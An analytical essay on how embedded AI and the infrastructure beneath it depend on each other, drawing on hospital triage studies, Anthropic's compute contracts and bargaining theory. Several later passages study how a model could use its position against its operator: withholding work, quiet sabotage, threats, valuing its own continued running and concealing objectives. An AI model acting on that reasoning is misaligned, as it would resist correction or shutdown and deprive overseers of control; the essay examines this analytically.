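# Mutual dependence between embedded AI and the infrastructure it runs on

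## What an embedded AI system relies on and what relies on it

An embedded AI system is one that other systems and organizations rely on in their daily operation. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* gives examples ranging from power grids and banking to hospitals and national defense. People who build their work around such a system come to need it, which gives whoever can withhold it a kind of influence called positional leverage. The system also has a reverse dependence on things that people control, including chips, data centers, purchased electricity and, usually, a contract with a cloud company.

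### Triage in three emergency departments

Between May 2021 and April 2023, three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health System started using an AI tool for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. The tool uses information the nurse already records, such as age, vital signs and the patient's main complaint. It estimates the risk of three outcomes (death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to the hospital) and uses these estimates to recommend a triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds with a short explanation, and the nurse can overrule it.

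*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart, Sangal and colleagues, 2026) compared the 180 days before the tool arrived at each site with the 180 days after. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Hospitals commonly send such patients to fast-track areas, some of which need no beds. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the departments handled 9.6% more visits (7,795) with no added staff or space. Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells the tool, paid for the study, and two of the researchers are entitled to royalties on the tool. A before-and-after comparison inside one health system also can't fully separate the software's effects from those of other changes in those years, including a pandemic.

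If the numbers are roughly right and the tool stopped working, nurses could still triage patients that morning. But more patients would probably be assigned to the ambiguous middle level again, where waits are longest, and there are no extra staff for the extra visits. The hospital's loss on the first day (its sensitivity) would differ from the loss that remained after it had hired and retrained staff (its vulnerability). The money at stake is also hard to estimate. Levin and colleagues measured $15.4 million in added revenue, but the added operating margin is $12.6 million if most hospital costs are fixed and only $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit.

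The tool in turn needs nurses to type in the data, a records system to pass it along, a server and power. A model that computes three probabilities from a patient's intake form can probably run on an ordinary machine in the hospital's basement. Hospitals are now also buying large language models. In May 2026, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles deployed a decision-support product from OpenEvidence inside Epic, the software that holds its patient records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 health systems that have signed enterprise AI deals in 2026* (2026). Large models need specialized chips in data centers that the hospital doesn't own, and that the model's maker often doesn't own either.

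### How a system becomes embedded

A doctor who asks a chatbot a question now and then can stop tomorrow. Embedding starts when stopping requires changing something else as well.

Often the change is in how people organize the work. A fast-track area makes sense only if it gets the right patients, and the Yale tool sends more of them there. Inspira Health, a four-hospital system in New Jersey, redesigned key clinical roles while it was building AI into triage, according to its managers in *AI and triage redesign*, sponsored content in Becker's Hospital Review made with the vendor. If such a department lost the software, its job descriptions would no longer fit the work.

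Automatic calls from other software are less visible. *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a triage tool called KATE used at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts. The nurse enters the patient's data into the medical record as before. The algorithm automatically reads the entry along with the patient's history, and alerts the nurse if a different urgency level looks more appropriate. Here a person still receives the output. When another program receives such output and uses it to order a test or assign a room, a missing answer can halt a process that nobody remembers connecting to an AI system.

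Doctors who rely on an AI tool may lose some of their skill at working without it. Four colonoscopy centers in Poland introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021, and researchers studied how well doctors did on the procedures they still performed without it. According to The ASCO Post, the study covered 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and 1,443 unassisted procedures, 795 before the tool arrived and 648 after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before the tool arrived and 22.4% after. Scientific American reports that each period lasted three months, which is a short time to lose skill that took years to build. The study was observational and involved a single AI system, as The Decoder notes, so something other than the tool may explain part of the drop. It also included only highly experienced doctors, and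 trainees who have always worked with the tool presumably have less skill to fall back on.

A chokepoint is a position in a network through which much of the traffic or work must pass. The triage desk is one, since nearly every patient passes through it. Software at the desk is only partly a chokepoint while nurses can overrule it and still know how to do the job without it. It becomes a chokepoint itself as nurses lose that skill and other programs come to depend on its output.

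### Down the stack

Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and a hospital's daily use of a model involves nothing else. Training is needed only to make the next model. The layers beneath inference, together called the stack, have different owners and fail at different speeds.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it | How soon its loss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The stored numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with access can copy them like a file | The company that runs the model, and any cloud company holding a copy | At once if no other copy is within reach; hardly at all if one is |
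| Serving software | Loads the weights, assigns requests to machines, returns answers | The company that runs the model, or the cloud company where it does the serving | At once for a crash; slowly for a subtle fault |
| Accelerators | Chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, built for the arithmetic that AI models need | Usually the cloud company | At once, unless spare machines take over |
| Data center | Houses, powers and cools the machines | The cloud company or its landlord | At once for a destroyed building |
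| Network | Carries requests and answers | Telecom carriers and cloud companies | At once |
| Electricity | Powers the chips and the cooling | Utilities, grid operators and their regulators | At once, unless batteries and generators take over |
| Cloud contract | Gives the right to use the machines | The two companies that signed it, and the courts | After the notice period |
| Chip supply | Provides accelerators for growth and replacement | Chip designers, foundries and governments that restrict exports | Over months or years; installed chips keep working |

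Anthropic's model Claude is an unusually well-documented example because the company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock offering, in October 2026.

One company can own a model's weights while another holds a copy of them. Amazon sells access to other companies' models, including Claude, through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Amazon deploys each provider's models in dedicated accounts that the providers cannot access. So when a hospital uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's machines run a copy that Anthropic can't reach. Anthropic still has its contract, but in a dispute Amazon would be better placed to shut that copy off.

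Faults in serving software can make a model's answers worse while the service stays up. In September 2025 Anthropic blamed a period of worse answers from Claude on infrastructure bugs alone. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who quoted its explanation, counted three bugs. In the opinion essay *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) worries that a provider or its home government could deliberately slow a customer's responses or quietly lower their accuracy, then deny it. The essay documents no such case with an AI model.

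Accelerators are the layer where Anthropic has done most to avoid relying on a single supplier. Its software, which took years of investment to build, spreads work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to the prospectus as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). But any change to the infrastructure needs checking on every type of chip (InfoQ, 2025). The serving system also ties each session to a particular server so that it can reuse earlier computation, according to notes by Lockwood. Suddenly moving traffic to another host would lose some of that work, even if the second host had room.

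Herrera and Kahn (2026) write in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and similar firms own the data centers and GPUs that Claude runs on. Anthropic has begun a program of dedicated data centers, but there too its partners secure the land and power and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Data centers are also physical targets. Gupta notes that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026. Her essay also shows how machines can depend on networks. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their Starlink satellite connection partway and washed ashore.

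Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies have since expanded the deal, and neither can give notice until initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the amended prospectus in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or quit with little or no notice, Herrera and Kahn report, while Anthropic must pay for much of at least $475 billion in cloud purchases regardless of how much its customers use. Under these contracts, a hospital can leave Anthropic much more easily than Anthropic can leave Amazon, although the contract terms don't include the hospital's cost of retraining nurses.

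Chip supply is the slowest layer. Taiwan has most of the world's capacity for advanced chips, and a new foundry takes five years to build, according to Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*. They treat the making of large models as a process in which no input can stand in for another, and score the industry's vulnerability as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{5}F_i^{\alpha_i}$$

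Here $F_i$, between 0 and 1, is the expected ability of each input's supply chain to sustain production. The five inputs are compute, data, talent, capital and energy, and the exponents $\alpha_i$, which add up to 1, set each input's weight. If any $F_i$ falls to zero, the score rises to 1, its maximum, regardless of the other inputs. Partial shortages raise the score much less. With equal exponents, setting one $F_i$ to 0.5 and the other four to 1 gives a score of only 0.13.

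Pirrone and colleagues calculate a score of 0.82 for six leading developers, with energy the weakest of the inputs they highlight. This score describes the production of new models, but a hospital only needs to run an existing model, for which new training data and top researchers matter little. The score also leaves out timing, which is the main difference between a power cut and a foundry closure.

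### Whose leverage it is

The phrase "the AI's leverage" conflates three parties with different interests: the AI system, the operator and the host. The operator is the company or agency that runs a model and decides how it is used. The host supplies the operator with servers, network or cloud services. For Claude, the operator is mainly Anthropic, and the hosts include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. These roles can blur. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, the host runs the model, and the model's maker has no access to the account where it runs.

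The operator and its hosts also depend on each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing capacity, compete with it, own stakes in it and buy its products, according to Forlini. Amazon invested about $8 billion from 2023 on, and a company filing in April valued its stake at roughly $74 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A host in that position could stop Claude within the hour, but doing so would wreck its own investment. The host's interests still differ from the operator's, and the prospectus warns that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first.

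Anthropic currently holds most of the leverage that comes from people needing Claude. It sets the prices, writes the terms of use and decides whom to refuse. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that early in 2026 the company declined to give the US military permission to use its models for every lawful purpose. The government retaliated against Anthropic, which is now fighting the retaliation in court. After the stock offering, an entity run by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most matters, and a trust will generally have the authority to elect a majority of the board. Claude has no vote and is not a party to the lawsuit. Gupta argues that a provider's home state can put decisive pressure on it whatever its stated ethical commitments, so a foreign customer may in effect depend on the US or Chinese government.

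To use the position for its own ends, a model would need aims that differ from the operator's and stay consistent across many copies and sessions, since one conversation in one hospital gives it very little leverage. It would also need a way to withhold good work where the loss would cause harm. And the operator would have to be unable to retrain it, replace it or restore an older version before the damage became serious. A model that sabotages quietly may escape correction, but it can't win concessions without making its demand known, which would let the operator identify which weights to take offline.

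Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company warns in its prospectus that misaligned behavior in this work could leave models operating outside its intended controls. It adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Risk disclosures list what might go wrong, so these passages are not evidence that a model has bargained with anyone, but they do bear on whether an operator could replace a model in time. Claude is also embedded in Anthropic, and the people who would have to detect and retrain a misbehaving model do much of their work with Claude.

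A model could also benefit from its position without wanting anything. An operator that earns billions from a model has reason to keep it running and to resist customers, hosts or officials who want it turned off. The operator would be protecting its revenue, but an outside observer might find the result hard to tell apart from self-preservation by the model.

Leverage lasts only as long as the machines do, whoever holds it, and the machines need people unless AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could maintain and multiply themselves without human labor. It is unclear whether this reverse dependence cancels the positional leverage that comes from being needed and, if it does, for how long, as AI takes over more of the work of running and designing its own infrastructure.

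## How unequal dependence becomes bargaining power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country's total gain from trade is also what it would lose if the trade stopped, so its partners can threaten to take that gain away. A state gains influence if a stoppage would hurt its partners more than itself. Hirschman called this the influence effect, and Nazi Germany's trade with eastern Europe was a leading example.

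Hirschman thought ordinary trade between a big country and a small one could be enough to give the big one influence, without subsidies or even a deliberate policy, as Wagner (1988) points out in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*. Some readers thought he meant only that subsidies buy influence, since Germany paid more than world prices for eastern European exports. A company that only wants to sell triage software may also gain influence without planning to, if after a few years its customers can't easily do without it.

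Hirschman's book went almost unnoticed at first, but Eichengreen (2026) describes a strong revival of the field it founded. Ernest Liu and David Yang turned the idea into a measurement in *International Power* (2025). They compare the share of imports that each country in a pair buys from the other, sector by sector, and give more weight to goods that are hard to replace. By this measure, China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). A similar comparison between a hospital and a large AI company would probably be very lopsided. The company's model might handle most of the hospital's triage, while the hospital's payments would be a tiny fraction of the company's revenue.

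### Dependence as the cost of leaving

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, extended the idea to any two people or groups. He wrote it as an equation:

$$P_{ab}=D_{ba}$$

A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B cares about the goals that A can help it reach, and falls as B finds other ways to reach them, allowing for the drawbacks of those alternatives. A has this power even if it never uses it, but the power becomes visible only when A demands something that B doesn't want to give.

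Emerson objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. An AI company can dictate terms to a small hospital and still have to accept its cloud provider's terms. He also argued that two equal dependences don't cancel out. Two casual friends and two people who can't live without each other may both be in balanced relationships, but the second pair can control each other far more. He therefore treated the difference between the two dependences, which gives one side its advantage, separately from their average, which measures how tightly the two sides are bound together. By this reasoning, an AI system's need for electricity and chips would not erase the influence it gets from being needed, and both sides would have a great deal of power over each other.

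Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) is associated with the distinction between sensitivity, the loss before a party can adjust, and vulnerability, the loss that remains afterwards. A hospital that loses its triage software with a full waiting room may be very sensitive, but it isn't very vulnerable if it can retrain its nurses within a month.

Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, argued that only vulnerability matches what people have usually meant by dependence in world affairs, citing a seventeenth-century remark about depending on foreign countries for hemp. He defined dependence as the opportunity cost of breaking a relationship, meaning what a party would lose by switching to its most likely alternative. Keohane and Nye had objected that some interdependent relationships, such as an arms race, may benefit neither side. Baldwin replied that either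 side can stop racing, and that each continues because it expects stopping to be worse. By his definition, a hospital that is unhappy with its AI contract still depends on it if ending the contract would leave the hospital worse off.

Baldwin also judged what each party would lose by leaving according to that party's own values. If a party would consider itself no worse off after a break, it doesn't depend on the relationship, even if an outsider thinks it should. This matters much more when one party may be a machine than when both are countries or companies.

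### The Nash split

These theories identify which party has the advantage, but not how much that party gains from it. John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), gave a formula for cases where two parties can produce something together and must agree on how to divide it. He assumed that a reasonable division should waste nothing and treat identically placed parties alike. It also should not change when someone measures a party's satisfaction in different units, or removes options that the parties would not have chosen anyway. The only rule that meets all of these conditions is to choose the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

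Each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if the sides reach no deal and the relationship ends. Suppose a hospital and an AI supplier create a joint value of $V$, and their disagreement payoffs are $d_h$ and $d_a$. The surplus is what the deal adds, $V-d_h-d_a$. The two gains must sum to the surplus, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. For the hospital, this is

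$$x_h=d_h+\tfrac{1}{2}(V-d_h-d_a)=\tfrac{1}{2}(V+d_h-d_a)$$

Suppose the hospital and the AI side together produce value worth 100 a year, all of which reaches the hospital as better care and extra revenue, and the hospital pays the AI side a price out of it. Without the AI, the hospital would get 40 from the same work. Without the hospital, the AI side could earn 10 by using its machines elsewhere. Working together therefore creates a surplus of 50. If they split it equally, the hospital keeps 65 and pays 35. The table shows how the price changes when either side's alternatives improve.

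| Situation | Hospital without the AI | AI side without the hospital | Surplus | Hospital gets | AI side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Hospital finds a substitute worth 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| AI side can get 40 elsewhere | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Each unit added to one side's disagreement payoff moves half a unit of the joint value to that side. Emerson listed four ways the weaker party can restore balance, each of which changes how much one side needs the deal. The weaker party can care less about the goal, find alternatives, make the stronger party care more, or deny the stronger party its alternatives. A hospital that finds a substitute is using the second method. Hospitals that form a buying group and refuse to deal separately are using the fourth, because they deny the AI side its other customers. This could move the hospitals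 from the last row of the table back to the first.

Emerson distinguished these changes from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values until the demands hurt less. A hospital that comes to see a supplier's requests for patient data as normal will feel better about the contract but remain just as dependent.

The even split assumes that each unit of money matters equally to both sides. If the first few units matter far more to the hospital than later ones, perhaps because it is close to bankruptcy, the Nash rule gives it less than half the surplus. The hospital would accept a smaller share rather than risk getting no deal.

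### What counts as an alternative, and who can wait

The second row of the table depends on how the hospital would use its substitute. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, derived the Nash split from two models in which the sides take turns making offers. Both models lead to the Nash split as the pressure to settle becomes very small, but they require different disagreement payoffs. If the sides settle because they lose by waiting, the disagreement payoff is what each side gets during the dispute. If they settle because the talks might collapse, it is what each side gets after a collapse.

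An alternative that a party can use only by leaving for good has a weaker effect. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested the prediction that such an option affects the deal only if the bargainer would really take it, and the results fitted well. Suppose the hospital could switch to a substitute worth 60 to it, but only by ending the contract. It already gets 65, so it has no reason to switch, and the AI side can ignore the threat. The simple formula would wrongly raise the hospital's share to 75. If the substitute is worth 80, the AI side only has to match it, so the hospital gets 80 and the AI side gets 20, instead of the 85 and 15 that the formula gives.

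A hospital therefore gets more bargaining power from a backup system that is already running than from the option of switching to a competitor. If the hospital can use a backup worth 60 during the dispute, the simple formula applies and the hospital gets 75.

The split also depends on patience. In the model where both sides lose by waiting, they divide the surplus in inverse proportion to how heavily they discount delay. If the hospital discounts delay four times as heavily as the AI side, it gets only a fifth of the surplus of 50 and ends up with 50 instead of 65, although its alternatives haven't changed. Wagner adds that the side with less need may also be less patient, in which case the two effects oppose each other.

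This is a reason to keep sensitivity in the account, even if Baldwin was right about the word. Suppose the hospital gets nothing from the affected work in the first days after losing the AI, because nobody remembers the old procedure. In a dispute that both sides expect to last only days, its disagreement payoff is 0 and it would pay 55. After a few months of adjustment, its payoff is back at 40 and it would pay 35. If it has a substitute worth 80 running after a year, it would pay 15. The AI supplier should therefore want a short dispute at a bad time for the hospital, and the hospital should want to be able to hold out until it has adjusted.

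### Wagner's objection

In all three rows of the table, the two sides lose the same amount if the deal ends. In the starting case, the hospital falls from 65 to 40 and the AI side from 35 to 10, so both lose 25. The AI side loses a larger proportion, most of what it has. But the price already reflects any extra need for the deal, so neither side has any left for the other to exploit.

Wagner argued, against Hirschman and against Keohane and Nye, that the less dependent side may get better economic terms but doesn't automatically get political influence as well. To win a concession on some other matter, it has to give up part of those terms, and it will do so only if the trade leaves both sides better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone. Whether such a trade exists has nothing to do with which side is more dependent, or by how much.

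Suppose the AI side wants the hospital to drop an outside audit of the software, which would be worth 10 to the AI side. If dropping the audit costs the hospital 6, the AI side can cut its price by 8, from 35 to 27, and both sides gain 2. If dropping it costs the hospital 12, no price cut can satisfy both sides, and the audit stays. Both outcomes are the same if the hospital has a substitute worth 80 and the original price was 15. In the first case the AI side buys the concession, and a supplier with no leverage could buy it on the same terms.

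The objection doesn't depend on the details of Nash's formula. It requires only the assumption that bargainers use every available gain, so anyone who rejects the objection has to explain why real bargainers might not. There are several good explanations, and they show how much of Hirschman's theory still holds.

Prices can lag behind dependence. Suppose the hospital signed its contract when its nurses could do the work nearly as well by hand. Its disagreement payoff was 80, and it agreed to pay 15. Five years later, the nurses have lost practice, the hospital has rearranged its departments around the software, and its disagreement payoff is 40. A new negotiation would put the price at 35. The AI side now has leverage worth 20 a year that the contract doesn't reflect, and it can use this to get money or another concession, such as an end to the audit. Dependence ordinarily grows this way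 as AI becomes embedded, so gaps between old terms and present need may be common.

Competition can also hold prices below what buyers would pay. If two suppliers offer similar systems, the hospital depends little on either one, but it may depend heavily on having one of them. Anyone who could withdraw both at once, such as a government with authority over both companies, would have leverage that neither company's price reflects. Wagner's own reasoning allows for this. He notes that a large state loses the chance to use its trade for influence if it already sets its tariffs to get the best terms, which implies that a state that hasn't done so may have some leverage left.

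The price may also fall well short of what the service is worth. Wagner concedes that when an interruption forces people to ration a good other than by price, as can happen with oil, the supplier's bargaining power may exceed its market power. Emergency departments routinely ration care by urgency, treating chest pain before a sprained ankle, so a hospital's spending on triage software is a poor guide to what a public official would concede to get it back.

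Finally, the parties may not know each other's alternatives, or even their own. If both knew all the payoffs, they would settle at once and neither would cut the other off. Bargaining theory explains drawn-out disputes by this incomplete information, which Wagner's two-party model leaves out. A hospital that has never run for a week without its software doesn't know whether its disagreement payoff is 40 or 10, and its supplier may be guessing too. Outages and drills could provide better estimates of what the hospital would lose.

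In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) criticized his earlier book for ignoring how unequal dependence creates forces that counteract it. The weaker country may want its freedom more than the stronger one wants to dominate it. It can also concentrate on one or two partners, while the stronger country must divide its attention among many. A hospital has the same advantage over a supplier with thousands of customers. A model running as many copies at once would not have to divide its attention this way, although the copies would need a way to act together.

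### Applying the theory to AI systems

The AI side of the example consists of several parties. The operator receives the 35 and pays its host out of it, and the model receives nothing. If the host can block the deal on its own, and would get nothing without it, an even three-way division of the gains gives each party about 16.7 above its disagreement payoff. The hospital then keeps 56.7 instead of 65. If the model could withhold its own work, it would also have a veto, which would reduce everyone else's share again.

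But a veto lasts only while the others can't replace the party that holds it. An operator that can restore last month's model with little loss of quality has no reason to concede much to the current one. This three-way arithmetic is also only a rough guide. Wagner warns that bargaining among more than two parties is hard to analyze, and thinks unequal dependence would matter even less there.

For now the operator does the bargaining, and the theory fits it well. The operator has revenue to lose, can usually sell the same computing capacity to another customer, and makes contracts that courts enforce. Its patience is harder to judge. A company with many customers can wait out one hospital, but it can't wait out all its customers if, like Anthropic, it owes its hosts hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not customers stay.

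Unlike a death, a shutdown can be reversed if the operator keeps the model's weights. A model that cared about some distant goal might therefore lose only time, and if it discounted delay very little, it could bargain very patiently. But the delay may also weaken its bargaining position, because newer models will have taken over the work that made it hard to replace. Stored weights also make it easier for the people bargaining with the model to carry out a threat to shut it down, because they wouldn't destroy something worth billions and could restart the model if the hospital couldn't cope.

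A model might also not care whether it runs, but only if it wants nothing that running would help it achieve. In Emerson's terms, it would have no motivational investment in what people control, so its dependence would be zero and a threat to turn it off would give nobody influence over it. Baldwin would also say that it isn't dependent. Almost any goal in the world would give a model some reason to keep running, since it can't pursue the goal while it is off. A model with no goals would make no demands, so although the hospital would still need it, only the operator could ask for anything in return.

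Bargaining theory covers the threat to cut off a machine's power, which works only if the machine would rather avoid losing it. Actually cutting the power stops the machine even if it has no preference. People's control over hardware could therefore be very valuable even where it gives them no bargaining power, provided they can bear the loss when they use it.

### What makes a threat believable

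In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to situations in which the parties can choose what to threaten. Each side's share depends on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so a side can gain by threatening something that hurts both if it hurts the other more. Suppose the AI side threatens to leave without notice and take the hospital's settings with it. Leaving this way would reduce the hospital's disagreement payoff from 40 to 20, and lawsuits would reduce the AI side's from 10 to 5. If the hospital believes the threat, its share falls from 65 to 57.5 and the AI side's rises from 35 to 42.5.

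Nash assumed that something forces the parties to carry out their threats if the talks fail, but usually nothing does. If the hospital refuses, the AI side would do better to leave without doing damage and get 10 than to do damage and get 5, and better still to stay at the old price of 35. A hospital that works this out will refuse, because it won't believe the threat.

The size of the demand matters as well. In the starting case the hospital gains 25 from the relationship. If the AI side demands another 30, the hospital will switch the system off, since agreeing would leave it with 35 and it can get 40 alone. If the AI side demands 20, agreeing would leave the hospital with 45, so it is better off agreeing if this is the last demand. A hospital that expects another demand next year has reason to refuse now, even at a loss.

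Baldwin retells an early illustration of the problem by Norman Angell, a British writer on international relations. Two men are in a leaky boat far from shore, and one has to row while the other bails. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder. The bailer points out that the rower would then drown too. Angell concluded that force becomes less effective as interdependence grows, a claim Baldwin considers plausible but open to testing. Angell's book appeared in 1914, the year European countries that traded heavily with one another went to war.

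When cutting off the other side would ruin both, a smaller threat is more believable. An AI supplier could delay upgrades or answer support calls late, and a hospital could move a tenth of its patients to another system. Such steps hurt both sides a little without immediately ruining either, so each has reason to believe the other would take them. A party can also make its threat more believable by making it automatic, for example with software that stops when a payment fails. Concern for its reputation can have the same effect. A supplier with a thousand customers might accept a loss on one of them to show the rest that it carries out its threats, although some of the others would probably start looking for a substitute.

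If a model wanted something from people but didn't mind being switched off, its threats would be unusually believable because it would lose little by carrying them out. Warning it that it would suffer too would not work. People would then have to rely on their ability to stop the system and manage without it.

A threat produces a deal only if the threatened party believes both the threat and that giving in will end the danger. A hospital that gives in to a model has no obvious way to check that every copy will keep the agreement. The model would have at least as much trouble trusting its operator, because a company that promised to keep it running unchanged would still have the weights and could retrain it the next day.

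## Measuring who loses more when people and AI systems are disconnected

A hospital can't judge a threat to cut off its AI system unless it knows what it would lose. A party's disconnection loss is what it loses when people and an AI system no longer have access to each other, for a stated scope and duration. The scope may be one model, one provider or all AI, and the disconnection may last an hour, a month or forever. The party that loses most in one case may lose very little in another.

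### How scope and duration change the ranking

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company's statement, quoted by the British broadcaster LBC (2026), distinguished these two from all its other models. A customer who could fall back on an older Claude model lost only the difference in quality, plus the trouble of switching, which is much less than what AI as a whole was worth to that customer.

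Who loses more depends partly on how long the disconnection lasts. Users usually lose most at the start, before they adjust. An operator loses only an hour's fees in an hour's outage, but its losses grow in a longer one as customers leave for good. The table shows which parties would plausibly lose most in each case.

| | An hour | A month | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Users whose software calls that model and nothing else | The operator, if customers try a competitor and stay there | The model, if it has goals that its successors don't share |
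| One provider | Users with no backup, such as a busy emergency department | The operator, while most users switch | The operator and its investors |
| All AI | Users whose work stops without it | Users, since no competitor can take over | Operators and their hosts at first; users too, if they can't return to the old methods |

The losses also depend on how many users are cut off at once. A supplier with a thousand hospital customers loses little if one leaves but loses its whole business if they all leave together, while each hospital loses about as much either way. Advance notice matters too, because in a planned phase-out, such as the Pentagon's phase-out of Claude in 2026, users can do some of their adjusting before they lose access.

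### Valuing AI by what people spend on it

Economists have a shortcut for estimating what a country loses when something goes wrong with one of its inputs. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output in proportion to that producer's sales as a share of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, start from this result, which for small changes is

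$$\Delta\log Y\approx\lambda\,\Delta\log A$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $A$ is the producer's productivity, and $\lambda$ is its sales divided by GDP. If sales of AI services equal 1% of GDP and these services become 10% less productive, output falls by about 0.1%. The theorem holds because buyers keep buying until one more unit is worth only its price. The price therefore measures what they lose by giving up the last unit, but they may value earlier units far more.

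Baqaee and Farhi illustrate the problem with Walmart and electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Under the theorem, equal shocks to the two would reduce output by the same amount, although a large power failure would clearly do more damage. Their correction tracks how an input's share of spending changes as it becomes scarce. When buyers can't replace an input, they bid up its price, its share rises, and the loss grows faster than the shortage. The correction raises the estimated cost of the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%.

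They also point out that firms within a sector can usually replace one another, while whole sectors usually can't. The theorem therefore tends to overstate the harm from losing part of one firm's output and understate the harm from losing part of a sector's. This is a good reason to measure the loss of one AI provider separately from the loss of all AI.

A worked example shows how much depends on replacement. Suppose an economy devotes 1% of its spending to AI. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, used the same share for natural gas in Germany, so their arithmetic carries over. Let $s$ be the input's initial share of spending and $g$ the fraction of the supply that remains. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily other inputs can take its place, with 0 meaning not at all. Output as a fraction of its old level is then

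$$\frac{Y}{Y_0}=\left[s\,g^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-s)\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

The first column of results below matches the figures of Moll and colleagues. The other two apply the same formula to larger cuts.

| How easily other inputs replace AI | Output lost if AI supply falls 20% | If it falls 50% | If it falls 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all ($\sigma=0$) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Barely ($\sigma=0.05$) | 2.7% | 36% | 87% |
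| Fairly easily ($\sigma=1$) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

For a 20% cut, even a little replacement of AI reduces the loss by a factor of more than seven. Moll and colleagues stress this result, which is correct for the shortage they studied. But the benefit mostly disappears for a 90% cut, where the loss with a little replacement is nearly as large as with none.

For a complete outage, which is a 100% cut, the formula gives zero output for any $\sigma$ of 1 or less. That can't be right for a permanent loss if people can return to older methods, because economies ran without large language models until recently. With $\sigma=2$, losing AI completely reduces output by only 2%. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how well the older methods still work, which spending figures don't measure. Those figures also leave out people who use AI for free.

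### The forecast for Germany and the outcome

Germany's loss of Russian gas is a rare case in which economists used these tools before a large cutoff and could check their predictions afterwards. In March 2022, Moll and coauthors predicted that an immediate stop would reduce German output by 1% to 3% in the first year, compared with no stop. Studies funded by unions and business associations predicted 6% to 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF suggested that a stop could destroy the entire economy.

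One of the forecasters' calculations is short enough to repeat. It multiplies the fall in gas imports by the average of gas's share of spending before and after the shock:

$$\Delta\log E\approx\left(s+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta s\right)\Delta\log m$$

$E$ is national spending, adjusted for prices, and $m$ is the amount of gas imported. They assumed that imports would fall by 30%, so $\Delta\log m$ is about −0.36, and that gas's share of spending would quadruple from 1.2% to 4.8%. Using the average share of 3%, the loss is about 1% of spending. The formula also helps identify implausible forecasts, since a loss of 10% would require gas to take up a very large share of all spending.

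Russia reduced the flow of gas in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. Gas's share of spending roughly quadrupled. Output shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by almost 20%, but other industries declined only slightly, partly because companies could import products that take a lot of gas to make.

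Growth figures alone don't show how Germany would have done with the gas. Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, compared output with what five research institutes had forecast before the invasion. A year into the crisis, output was 4.3% below the forecast and real wages were 3.4% below. He notes that this gap includes all the war's effects, such as greater uncertainty and the monetary policy response. He says the predictions of larger losses were for a gas shortage that Germany avoided through government decisions and luck.

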